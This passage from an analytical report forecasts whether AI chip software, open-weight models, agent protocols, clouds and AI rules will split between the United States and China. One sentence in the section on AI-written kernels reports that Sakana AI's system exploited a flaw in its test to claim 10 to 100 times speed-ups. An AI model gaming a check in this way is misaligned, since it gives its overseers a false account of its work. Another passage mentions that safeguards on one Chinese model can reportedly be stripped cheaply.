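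*Portability layers* reduce the rewriting needed to move code between chips. Triton, a kernel language that OpenAI released in 2021, lets a programmer describe work on blocks of data and leaves most details to a compiler. PyTorch can generate Triton code automatically. Versions of Triton exist for Nvidia, AMD and Ascend chips, so the same source code can in principle run on all three.

The same code will not necessarily run fast on every chip. In a 2024 test on two Nvidia chips, PyTorch engineers replaced every CUDA kernel in two language models with Triton. The models ran at 62 to 82 percent of their original speed, so an operator would have needed 22 to 61 percent more chips to do the same work. Tuning the code for each chip can recover some of the lost speed, but it makes the code less portable.

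### Kernels written by AI

AI coding agents could reduce the work of porting because they can test the kernels they write. An agent compares a kernel's output with that of a slower version known to be correct, measures its speed and tries again. Early results were poor. In February 2025 Stanford researchers released KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks, and found that the best models matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20 percent of cases. That month the Japanese company Sakana AI announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, then found that its system had exploited a flaw in the test.

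By May 2025, Google's AlphaEvolve system had made an important kernel for training Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Google trains Gemini on its own chips rather than Nvidia's, so the result also showed that such methods can work outside CUDA.

Ascend is a harder target because there is much less public code for models to learn from. MultiKernelBench, a test from July 2025 that covers Nvidia, Huawei and Google chips, found that models did worse on the less familiar platforms. Two Chinese projects from January 2026 reduced the gap:

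- AscendKernelGen trained a model specifically on Ascend code. On the harder tasks, the share of kernels that compiled within ten attempts rose from zero to 95.5 percent, and 64.3 percent gave correct results.
- AscendCraft had a model write in a simpler intermediate language first, then translated the result into Ascend C. Of its kernels, 90.4 percent were correct and 46.2 percent were at least as fast as PyTorch's standard ones.

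These tests involved single kernels, many of them simple, rather than complete training systems with thousands of chips. Correct output on test data also doesn't guarantee stability over a long training run. But coding models have improved a great deal since January, so the figures probably understate what agents can do in December 2026.

Easy translation of CUDA code for other chips would make developers less dependent on CUDA, but like other adapters it would also give companies less reason to agree on one kernel language. It would not give Huawei more factories or lead either government to lift its restrictions.

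### How complete the break is

Some forecasts imply almost total separation. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect little room in that market for Nvidia or AMD. James argues that the H200 arrived too late to restore Nvidia's position. Both may be right about sales, but market share doesn't show how many chips China can make or what it needs to import to make them.

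Rhodium Group's analysis divides the technology into eight layers, from raw materials to applications, and finds that dependence is mutual. Foreign companies still supply about three quarters of the chipmaking equipment sold in China. But since mid-2024, sales by the five largest foreign suppliers have shrunk by about 3 percent a year, while those of the five largest Chinese suppliers have grown by 36 percent. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would push allies to stop servicing restricted equipment already in Chinese factories, which could disable some of the machines that make Huawei's chips.

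American data centres depend on China too. The fibre-optic cables that connect their servers contain germanium, and China produces about 79 percent of the world's supply. It restricted exports of the metal in 2023 in response to American chip controls.

Rhodium Group also considers China the only country that could credibly become highly self-sufficient in every layer, so it does not rule out a complete break later. Its index measures market share and production capacity, not compatibility. China could make all its own accelerators and still run PyTorch on them, much as it makes its own 5G equipment to a common standard.

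### Episode records

These records are not among the 34 historical cases because they describe the technology being forecast. CUDA and CANN were already incompatible when the American controls began, so their incompatibility alone is not evidence that the controls caused a split. The controls reach the five-year threshold in October 2027. The first adapter date is approximate.

| Technology | Year and cause of pressure | Split? | First practical adapter | Outcome |
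|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and kernel software | 2022, US export controls; 2025, Chinese purchase limits | Too early to classify as a national split | PyTorch plug-in for Ascend, about 2021 | Incompatible kernels under mostly shared frameworks in December 2026 |
| Scale-up links | 2022; US export controls, which favour Huawei's design in China | Too early to classify | Not needed within one supplier's system | Several commercial designs in both countries in December 2026 |

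## AI models, agent protocols, clouds and national rules

Nvidia's and Huawei's chips need different low-level software, but most of what runs on top of it crosses borders easily. American companies use Chinese models, and Chinese companies connect AI systems to other software through protocols that American companies designed. AI laws differ far more between countries than these technologies do. The United States and China have also each gathered a group of partner countries.

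### Chinese models on American servers

An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers and train it further on their own data. The weights don't depend on a particular chip, because the user's framework and kernels turn them into instructions for the hardware. A model that Alibaba trained in China therefore runs on Nvidia chips in the United States. Online services also use similar interfaces. DeepSeek's service accepts requests in a format that OpenAI introduced, so a programmer can often switch between the two by changing the web address and model name.

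Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of these models summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely Americans use these models.

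These details come from an investigation by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published on 20 November 2026. The chairs say that American developers offer no open-weight model with the same combination of price and performance. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares the trend with the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an American open-weight programme and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Congress has not made these recommendations law.

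The comparison with Huawei probably overstates how hard it would be to replace Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, whereas Britain gave its mobile operators until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei's 5G equipment. Most of the work is testing, because a new model may answer the same request differently. However, the chairs are right that models are harder to trace than radio masts. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling its customers, so a ban could be difficult to enforce even if companies could obey it fairly easily.

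A ban on use would also do little about one danger the chairs describe. They cite an American developer's report that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattack tools by itself, and they say users can strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Attackers could keep downloading the model whether or not American companies used it.

China may restrict the models too. According to the committee's report, Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Either step would affect future models more than existing ones, because a developer can't recall files that others have already copied. So far the Chinese government has promoted foreign use, and its cabinet has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".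 By Simcoe and Watson's test, this suggests that China wants its own technology to win, and limits on access would be evidence that its aim had changed.

### The dispute over distillation

*Distillation* means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. It requires a large collection of those answers but not the stronger model's weights. The chairs cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from, to collect answers from American models. The chairs conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on this practice.

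Beijing rejects the accusation and says the United States wants a monopoly on AI, according to ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026). When the chairs asked DoorDash for documents in August, *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven.

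Establishing that distillation took place is easier than showing how much it contributed to the Chinese models. American companies can look for suspicious accounts in their own records, but nobody can observe how good those models would have been without the copied answers. The American companies also compete with those they accuse. The dispute matters for compatibility mainly because it gives American companies a reason to block Chinese users. Blocking them would restrict access, but the models on both sides would still accept the same kinds of text and run on the same hardware.

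### Agent protocols: MCP and A2A

An *AI agent* is a model that carries out tasks by using other software, such as a calendar or a company's database. Without a common protocol, developers would need a separate connection for every pairing of agent and tool, which could mean 1,000 connections for 10 agents and 100 tools. If every agent and tool supports the same protocol, developers need only 110 implementations, one for each.

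Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in November 2024. A tool's owner runs a small program called an MCP server, and the agent connects to it in four steps:

1. The two programs agree on a version of the protocol and tell each other which features they support.
2. The agent's software asks for a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
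3. The model chooses a tool and supplies the inputs, for example a date and a city.
4. The server carries out the request and sends back the result.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent can then send it a task and track the task until it finishes, fails or needs more information. Neither agent has to reveal which model it uses or how it works.

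Both protocols began at American companies but now belong to the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Google handed over A2A in June 2025. Anthropic gave MCP to a new fund within the foundation in December 2025, with support from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. Anyone can use the specifications without permission, so the United States could not easily deny them to China the way it has denied chips.

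Chinese companies adopted MCP quickly. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent announced support in April 2025, and the payment service Alipay released an MCP server that lets agents request payments. Chinese developers have also designed alternatives, such as the Agent Network Protocol, which lets agents find and identify each other without a central directory. Chinese standards bodies have been preparing national specifications for connecting agents, but publishing a specification doesn't make it compulsory. WAPI, for example, threatened to split Wi-Fi only when the Chinese government required its use.

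Even if China made its own protocol compulsory, it would probably not divide agents for long. An MCP server is usually a thin layer over an existing interface, so a company could offer the same tool through both protocols, and coding agents could write most of the second version. Accounts and permission are a bigger obstacle. A foreign agent that fully supports MCP still can't pay through Alipay unless its user has an Alipay account. Companies also refuse agents from their own country. In December 2025, WeChat and other Chinese apps restricted a phone agent from ByteDance, which competes with their owners.

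### What a sovereign cloud changes

Most companies and governments use AI through a *cloud*, meaning computers they rent from a provider. Many providers now sell "sovereign" clouds, but they use the word for quite different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Location | Owner and operator | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American provider's ordinary European data centre | Europe | American company | American |
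| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, opened in January 2026 | Germany | Amazon, through a separate European subsidiary | American |
| Bleu | France | Orange and Capgemini, both French | Microsoft's software |
| OVHcloud | Mainly Europe | French company | Largely its own and open-source software, on American processors |

Storing data outside the United States gives little legal protection from American authorities by itself. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, they can order a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data are stored. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without France's agreement. A French-owned operator such as Bleu is better placed to refuse such an order, but it depends on Microsoft for updates, which an American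 export ban could stop.

*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) similarly distinguishes between data localisation and data sovereignty. *Data localisation* laws require companies to store data inside a country, although foreigners may still manage the data. *Data sovereignty* also requires control over the technology that stores and processes the data. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, is building its sovereign cloud with Microsoft and the local company Core42.

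Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture, also offer a mathematical reason why governments accept such compromises. In their model, a government chooses a level of openness O between 0 (isolation) and 1 (full participation in international networks). Setting the extra benefit of openness equal to its extra risk gives

O = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k

Here α is the weight that the government puts on sovereignty, *g* and *k* describe the benefits of openness, and λp is the cost of exposure to foreign suppliers. With the invented values *g* = 1, *k* = 10 and λp = 0.8, a government with α = 0.5 chooses an openness of 0.525, and one with α = 0.8 chooses 0.15. Openness falls to zero only when α reaches 0.92. This result assumes that the first steps towards openness bring the largest gains, and nobody has measured these quantities. But it is consistent with what governments have done,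 since even those that talk most about sovereignty usually keep some foreign technology.

Sovereign clouds have hardly affected compatibility. Amazon's European sovereign cloud offers largely the same services and programming interfaces as its ordinary cloud, although customers need a separate account. China set the precedent more than ten years ago by requiring foreign providers to work through local operators. A Chinese company has run Microsoft's cloud there since 2014, with separate accounts but much the same technology.

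Clouds differ more by company than by country, and moving a program that relies on one provider's special services can mean rewriting it. Common tools reduce this problem. For example, Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many computers, works on the main American, European and Chinese clouds. Under this report's definitions, the cloud layer is bridged.

The European Union is trying to make it easier to switch cloud providers while also favouring suppliers under European control. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires providers to help customers leave, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching. In October 2025 the European Commission published a framework for scoring the cloud services it buys on eight aspects of sovereignty, including jurisdiction, supply chain and technology. The highest level allows no critical dependence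 on suppliers outside the EU. The Tech Sovereignty Package of June 2026 has wider aims for critical technologies. These measures could move business to European providers, but the switching rules encourage common interfaces.

### Where one product can satisfy several laws

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the EU, China and the United States regulate similar AI systems with comparable aims but incompatible procedures, so companies repeat assessments. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* cites collections of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI and more than 200 American state and federal laws and regulations.

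| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | One AI Act, with duties that depend on risk | Several sets of rules on algorithms, data and generated content | No comprehensive federal law; state and local laws, plus voluntary federal guidance |
| Before use | Assessment and documentation of high-risk systems | Filing and security assessment for services that could influence public opinion | Varies; New York City requires a recent bias audit of automated hiring tools |
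| AI-generated content | Machine-readable marking | Visible labels and embedded data | Varies by state |

One product can often meet several of these requirements if its maker follows the strictest. A hiring tool, which the EU treats as high-risk, can come with European documentation and a New York bias audit. An image generator that adds a visible label and embedded data for China could use the same data to meet the European rule, if the technical details match. Compliance costs money, and Wasi and colleagues point out that it burdens small companies most, but it doesn't require a different technology.

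Rules about what a model may say are harder to combine. China requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and customers elsewhere would not want a chatbot with those restrictions, so a developer can put different filters around one model or train a second version. Rules on moving data abroad may force a company to run separate copies in different countries. In both cases the divergence comes from law rather than technology, because the foreign version would work in China as soon as the government allowed it.

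International standards have narrowed some differences. A joint committee of ISO and the IEC, whose members include the United States, China and many European countries, has worked on AI since 2017. In 2023 it published ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. China adopted it as a national standard the following year. But European standards bodies have been writing their own quality-management standard for the AI Act, because the act regulates the safety of particular products, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs itself.

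Wasi and colleagues suggest a more specific common format, an "AI nutrition label" that computers can read. It would record measurements of bias, energy use and the origin of the training data, and each government would set its own limits. Companies would report each fact once, although a product could still pass in one country and fail in another. Wasi and colleagues cite the software bill of materials as a precedent. This list of a program's components spread because the US government demanded it from suppliers. The House chairs' proposed list of AI models is similar, but one of its uses would be to find and remove Chinese models. A shared format can therefore also help a government keep foreign products out.

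### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States and China lead separate groups of countries on AI. The United States started Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the first signatories as the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and Britain. China announced the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan among the founding members. The Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026) reported that Vietnam, Iran and six other countries signed at the end of that month. The later count for WAICO comes from a Xinhua report of 9 November, and the later count for Pax Silica comes from the American think tank ITIF (2026).

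| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 7 (December 2025) | 29 (July 2026) |
| Later total | 25 (August 2026) | 38 (November 2026) |
| Form | Political declarations | Treaty organisation based in Shanghai |
| Main subjects | Minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure | AI governance and help for developing countries |

Pax Silica has several declarations, and countries can sign some without the others. The EU signed the main one in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). A separate statement with 35 signatories commits governments to favour growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). In November, ten countries, including India, signed another in San Francisco (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply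 Chains*, 2026). They promised to protect AI-related goods, software and knowledge jointly, along with ports, communications and energy supplies, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026). The agreement sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

Pax Silica partners can expect benefits such as faster, pre-approved shipments of technology (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). But membership doesn't guarantee access to American chips. Singapore was among the first signatories, yet the American export rule of November 2026 still requires a licence for sales there.

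WAICO offers developing countries training, joint projects and a say in the rules, which may be what many of them want most. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations before an international dialogue on AI in 2026, only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

Kazakhstan joined both groups, signing the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. As of October, no other country had signed both, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the British think tank RUSI. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips, and the first opened late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. Its two main Kazakh-language models build on weights from Meta. An American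 company plans a $10 billion data centre there with 100,000 accelerators. China supplies other parts of the country's AI systems, and local officials say it invested a record $2.8 billion in Kazakhstan in 2025.

Washington has signalled that it may not accept this for long. The State Department said it would not regard a country as a trusted partner if that country was also "substantively engaging" in efforts to promote "a competing vision for super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The statement doesn't define substantive engagement, which leaves room for negotiation. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* says Kazakhstan is reportedly under pressure to choose. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging".

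Choosing between the groups would not by itself make any equipment incompatible. If Kazakhstan left WAICO, its supercomputers and models would work as before. The 2012 telecommunications treaty similarly divided governments without affecting internet traffic.

Membership could still lead to a technical split indirectly. If the United States refused chips to WAICO members, some might buy Huawei's accelerators and rewrite their low-level software to run on them. WAICO could also start writing technical standards, and Kazakhstan hopes that membership will give it a voice in setting them. Neither group's declared aims include a separate standard for models or agents.

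### Episode records

These records, like those for AI chips, are not among the 34 historical cases. National AI laws and the two groups of countries have no rows, because neither is a technical standard. The adapter date is approximate.

| Technology | Year and cause of pressure | Split? | First practical adapter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 2026; US proposals to bar Chinese models, and possible Chinese limits on access | No | Not needed | Common in December 2026 |
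| Agent protocols | By 2025; Chinese work on national specifications | Too early to classify | Not needed while both countries use MCP | Largely common, with Chinese alternatives |
| Clouds | 2010s; Chinese rules on foreign providers, then European worries about American control | No; differences follow companies | Kubernetes, about 2015 | Bridged, with separate accounts and legal controls |

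## Indicators and likely timelines for AI infrastructure

Accelerator software is the part of AI infrastructure most likely to split along national lines by 2030, with a probability of about 73 percent. Open-weight models are the least likely, at about 7 percent. If accelerator software does split, adapters will probably let most users move between the resulting standards by 2030, which is faster than in most past cases.

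A split takes five years to confirm, so "by 2030" here means that it begins by the end of 2030 and lasts at least five years. Incompatibility between companies does not count as a national split. Accelerator software counts as split only if most new computing power in China comes from domestic chips, so that low-level code written for one country's usual chips needs porting before it runs on the other's.

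### Matching each layer to past cases

Accelerators become obsolete within years, so their software belongs in the category of replaced equipment, where half of past episodes led to a split. Scale-up links belong there too, because operators buy them with the chips. Clouds and agent protocols could develop as parallel services, which split in 58 percent of episodes. Open-weight models run on shared frameworks with national rules on top, much like the internet, so they fit the category of layered networks, which split in 13 percent of episodes.

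Each rate comes from 3 to 12 cases, so the circumstances of each layer matter as much as the rate itself. The adjustments below account for conversion cost, replacement cycles, adapters and denial by a supplier. Denial matters most at the start, because it stops users from staying with the common standard.

### The full calculation for accelerator software

The calculation uses *odds*, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 50 percent gives odds of 1, and 75 percent gives odds of 3. Each circumstance multiplies the odds by a factor.

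| Step | Multiplier | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for replaced equipment | | 1.00 | 50% |
| CUDA was already in wide use | ⅓ | 0.33 | 25% |
| Both governments restrict Nvidia's sales | 3 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Incompatible Chinese chips are already in mass production | 4 | 4.00 | 80% |
| Chinese supply is short, and some designs imitate CUDA | ⅔ | 2.67 | 73% |

The first adjustment reflects the seven failed attempts to split from an established standard. The multiplier is a third, rather than the lower figure those failures alone would suggest, because CUDA belongs to one company and AMD and Google have long worked outside it.

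In most of those seven cases, users could keep using the common standard, whereas Chinese companies often cannot buy the Nvidia chips they want. The consultancy BCG says China also now requires state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. Soviet computers, the closest precedent for being denied access, did split. But denying access does not always cause a split, since message formats stayed the same when Russian and Iranian banks were excluded from SWIFT.

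Production has the largest multiplier. China suspended its WAPI mandate in 2004 partly because almost no usable equipment existed, whereas Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments, according to TechNode.

The last adjustment goes the other way because China may not be able to make enough chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, or less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI also expects China's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory to run out this year. If domestic supply falls too far behind demand, Beijing might let in more Nvidia chips.

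Halving any one multiplier lowers the probability to 57 percent, and doubling it raises the probability to 84 percent. Starting from the 25 percent rate for episodes since 1990 would lower it to 47 percent, so the choice of reference class is still the largest source of doubt.

The estimate for bridging starts from the past splits with known adapter dates. About 20 percent had a practical adapter within 8 years and 40 percent within 13, which correspond to 2030 and 2035 if the clock starts with the American controls of 2022. The odds are therefore 0.25 and 0.67. Three circumstances change them:

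- Adapters are already in use (× 5). DeepSeek released an experimental model in September 2025 with first-day support for CANN, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN*. Its V4 model followed in April 2026. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that V4 worked immediately on Nvidia chips through vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running models. Huawei announced support within hours of the release, according to Chow and Chen in the South China Morning Post. Cambricon adapted V4 through vLLM and published its code. TrendForce, a market research firm, calls this the first time that Chinese chips had collectively supported a model on release day. Chips other than Nvidia's had usually lagged by months.
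- AI agents can write and test much of the remaining low-level code (× 4).
- Training is harder to move than everyday use (× ½). DeepSeek still trained V4 at least partly on Nvidia chips, according to BCG.

Together these multiply the odds by 10, which gives a 71 percent chance that a split would be bridged by 2030 and an 87 percent chance by 2035. The chance that a split occurs and is still unbridged at the end of 2030 is 73 percent of the remaining 29 percent, or about 21 percent.

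Reconvergence is less likely. Four of the six past splits in replaced equipment ended within 23 years, which here would mean by 2045. That gives starting odds of 2 to 1 in favor. But good adapters reduce the benefit of agreeing on one standard, and both governments now put some value on staying separate. Halving the odds for each of these reasons gives 1 to 2, or a 33 percent chance.

### Estimates for every layer

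The multipliers and probabilities below are judgements made for this report. The ranges come from halving and doubling the final odds. The 2035 odds are 1.5 times the 2030 odds because a split has five more years to begin. Whole numbers make the calculation easy to check, but none of the estimates is accurate to within a few percentage points.

| Layer | Base rate | Multiplier | Split by 2030 | Change from base rate | Split by 2035 |
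|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator software | 50% | 2.67 | 73% (57–84) | +23 points | 80% (67–89) |
| Scale-up links | 50% | 1 | 50% (33–67) | 0 | 60% (43–75) |
| Clouds | 58% | ¼ | 26% (15–41) | −32 | 34% (21–51) |
| Agent protocols | 58% | ⅛ | 15% (8–26) | −43 | 21% (12–34) |
| Open-weight models | 13% | ½ | 7% (3–13) | −6 | 10% (5–18) |

For scale-up links, export controls give an advantage to Huawei's design in China, but several designs compete within each country, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The estimated chance of a national split in clouds is well below the base rate because Chinese operators run American cloud software under licence and the main providers share tools such as Kubernetes. The estimate for agent protocols is furthest below its base rate, since companies in both countries already use MCP and a developer can add a second protocol with little work. Open-weight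 models run on either country's chips, and nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

For simplicity, the second table treats every layer as if it began to split in 2022, although some have not. This distorts the timelines less than it might seem, because programmers can write an adapter between two software systems much faster than railways could build one.

| Layer, if split | Bridged by 2030 | Bridged by 2035 | Reconverged by 2045 |
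|---|---|---|---|
| *Base rate from past splits* | *20%* | *40%* | *67% for replaced equipment, 37% for all splits* |
| Accelerator software | 71% (56–83) | 87% (77–93) | 33% (20–50) |
| Scale-up links | 11% (6–20) | 25% (14–40) | 33% (20–50) |
| Clouds | 71% (56–83) | 87% (77–93) | 22% (13–37) |
| Agent protocols | 83% (71–91) | 93% (87–96) | 54% (37–70) |
| Open-weight models | 83% (71–91) | 93% (87–96) | 54% (37–70) |

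Scale-up links are the only layer where bridging is less likely than in the past. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, mainstream AI frameworks support Huawei's link less well than Nvidia's. Customers also have little reason to connect the two.

### Eight indicators

An indicator should move an estimate according to how much more often it precedes splits than non-splits:

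New odds = old odds × P(signal if a split follows) / P(signal if none follows)

A government order that makes an incompatible design compulsory roughly triples the estimated odds of a split. Such orders preceded at least three of the ten past splits (Canada's railway gauge, 2G phones and 3G phones), while WAPI is the only clear example among the 12 episodes without a split. The ratio of these two rates is (3/10)/(1/12), or 3.6, but with so few cases a multiplier of 3 is precise enough. If China made its own agent protocol compulsory, the estimated odds of a split in that layer by 2030 would rise from 0.175 to 0.525, and the probability from 15 to 34 percent.

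The other multipliers are rougher judgements. Several indicators would probably appear together, so multiplying all of their effects would exaggerate the change.

| Indicator and threshold | Where to read it | Supporting case | Past false alarm | Effect on odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Domestic chips provide 70% of China's new AI computing power for a full year | IDC shipment counts, converted with Epoch AI's performance figures | PDC, Japan's own 2G standard | Mir: two thirds of Russian card transactions, but no technical split | Accelerator split × 2 |
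| 2. Two leading models in a row still run on only one country's chips three months after release | Release notes; vLLM and SGLang support lists | TD-SCDMA, which few phones supported | WAPI equipment that did not work with ordinary Wi-Fi | Accelerator bridging × ⅓; model split × 2 |
| 3. A Chinese company trains a model close to the American frontier entirely on domestic chips | Technical reports; independent benchmarks | The first Soviet computers | EVD players, which worked but sold poorly | Accelerator split × 1.5 |
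| 4. A government makes its own agent protocol compulsory and excludes MCP | Chinese national standards notices; procurement rules in both countries | China's order to use TD-SCDMA | WAPI; the American rule to buy OSI computers | Agent split × 3, or × 1.5 if the rule covers only government purchases |
| 5. The United States withdraws chip licences from a country because it belongs to WAICO | Export rules; State Department statements | CoCom's controls on the Soviet bloc | The sanctions warning that made Turkish banks drop Mir | Accelerator split × 1.2 |
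| 6. A government submits a rival 6G standard by February 2029 | The ITU's list of candidates | China's 3G proposal in 1998 | India's 5Gi | Every layer's split × 1.2 |
| 7. A government bars a rival from open frameworks, protocols or published weights | Export-control notices in both countries | CoCom's controls on computers | SWIFT exclusions, which left formats common | Model and agent splits × 2 |
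| 8. An outside developer trains a large model on both Nvidia and Huawei chips from one code base, losing less than 20% of the speed on either | Technical papers with published code | Phones for both GSM and CDMA | Early phones for both 1G and 2G, which buyers disliked | Accelerator bridging × 3 |

Every indicator has produced a false alarm before, so none is decisive alone. The first is also hard to interpret because IDC has not said which chips make up Nvidia's shipments. On Epoch AI's estimates, an average Huawei accelerator made in 2026 is worth about 0.59 H100s, so the 572,000 that Huawei shipped in the first half were worth about 336,000 H100s. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips. If all of them were H20s, at about 0.15 H100s each, they were worth about 100,000 H100s. But a B200 is worth about 2.3 H100s, so if more than roughly one in six of Nvidia's chips were banned B200s, Nvidia supplied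 more computing power than Huawei.

The second indicator currently points to compatibility, since DeepSeek V4 ran on both countries' chips at release. On the third indicator, Li reported in July that Nvidia still dominated the training of China's most advanced models. Zhipu trained GLM-Image entirely on Huawei's chips, but an image generator is a weaker test than a leading language model.

Some penalties for joining both blocs may come soon. *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (García-Herrero, 2026) mentions a reported American warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". However, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) that China needs to win over third countries, which gives the "swing countries" between the two powers some influence. A withdrawn licence would affect compatibility only if the country then switched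 to Huawei's chips, so the multiplier is small.

6G is on the list because a rival proposal would show that a government was again willing to pay for a separate standard when a common one was available. 6G itself has no direct effect on AI chips or models. *US rallies global partners on 6G as competition with China intensifies* (Chen, 2026) describes the American-led coalition as part of a race to shape international standards, but 3GPP's decision to build 6G on 5G technology makes a rival proposal less likely.

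The United States came close to the seventh threshold in June 2026. BCG reports that the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to a newly released model, and the company had to suspend access for everyone. The restriction was brief, according to García-Herrero. It applied to a closed model that customers use online, so it did not affect any shared format or protocol.

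### Published forecasts

BCG says that in 2024 countries and companies could still mix American and Chinese technology, but that within the US and China the room to do so "has almost closed". It calls the two systems "increasingly incompatible". For chips, this agrees with the estimates above, and BCG's main technical evidence is that most production CUDA code would need rewriting for CANN. But for clouds, its evidence is that domestic companies dominate each market, which does not show that their technology is incompatible. Airbnb's and DoorDash's use of Chinese models also suggests there is more room to mix than BCG implies.

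BCG accepts that open-weight models can still move between the two systems, but expects this to become gradually harder as each country optimises its models for its own hardware. The second indicator would show this change. The release of DeepSeek V4 is early evidence against this prediction, though it is only one model.

García-Herrero predicts that export controls can divide hardware but not fully separate models, because officials can count and stop chips, while open weights and distillation spread capabilities in ways that are hard to police. The estimates in the tables largely agree, but accelerator software complicates this distinction. It is easy to copy but tied to particular chips, so dividing the hardware can divide the software too.

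ScienceBlog's *Three AI Superpowers Are Developing Incompatible Technologies That May Never Converge* reports that three researchers at South China Normal University compared policy documents, patents, chip supply, benchmark scores for 13 models and nearly 500,000 research papers to study how AI is developing in the United States, China and Europe. They outline three scenarios for the next five years: growing incompatibility, managed competition with some shared standards, and a crisis that forces rapid coordination. They conclude that decisions in the next 24 to 36 months will probably shape AI for decades.

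These data show that the three powers have different priorities and strengths, but not that their systems are incompatible. For example, two models that score 95 and 90 on a set of benchmarks may run on the same chip. A short window for agreement is plausible for agent protocols, since all ten past splits began while a technology or generation was new. It is less convincing for AI as a whole, because mobile operators did not agree on 3G but converged on 4G about ten years later.

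Gartner (2026), another consultancy, predicts that 35 percent of countries will be locked into region-specific AI platforms by 2027, up from 5 percent about two years earlier. Gartner does not say how it would measure lock-in, and a country could depend on a local model that still used common software. Gartner also advises companies to build systems that can switch between models, which would make lock-in less likely.

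Questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are easier to check. Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024) concerns whether a Chinese company will train a frontier model mainly on Chinese chips before 2027. At one point, 27 forecasters put the chance at 71 percent. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 85.00% on 2025-09-12* (2025) gave a 44 percent chance that the forecast would exceed 85 percent a week later, so it was probably close to that level by then. The original question closes on 31 December 2026. A yes would nearly satisfy the third indicator, which requires a company to use only domestic chips.

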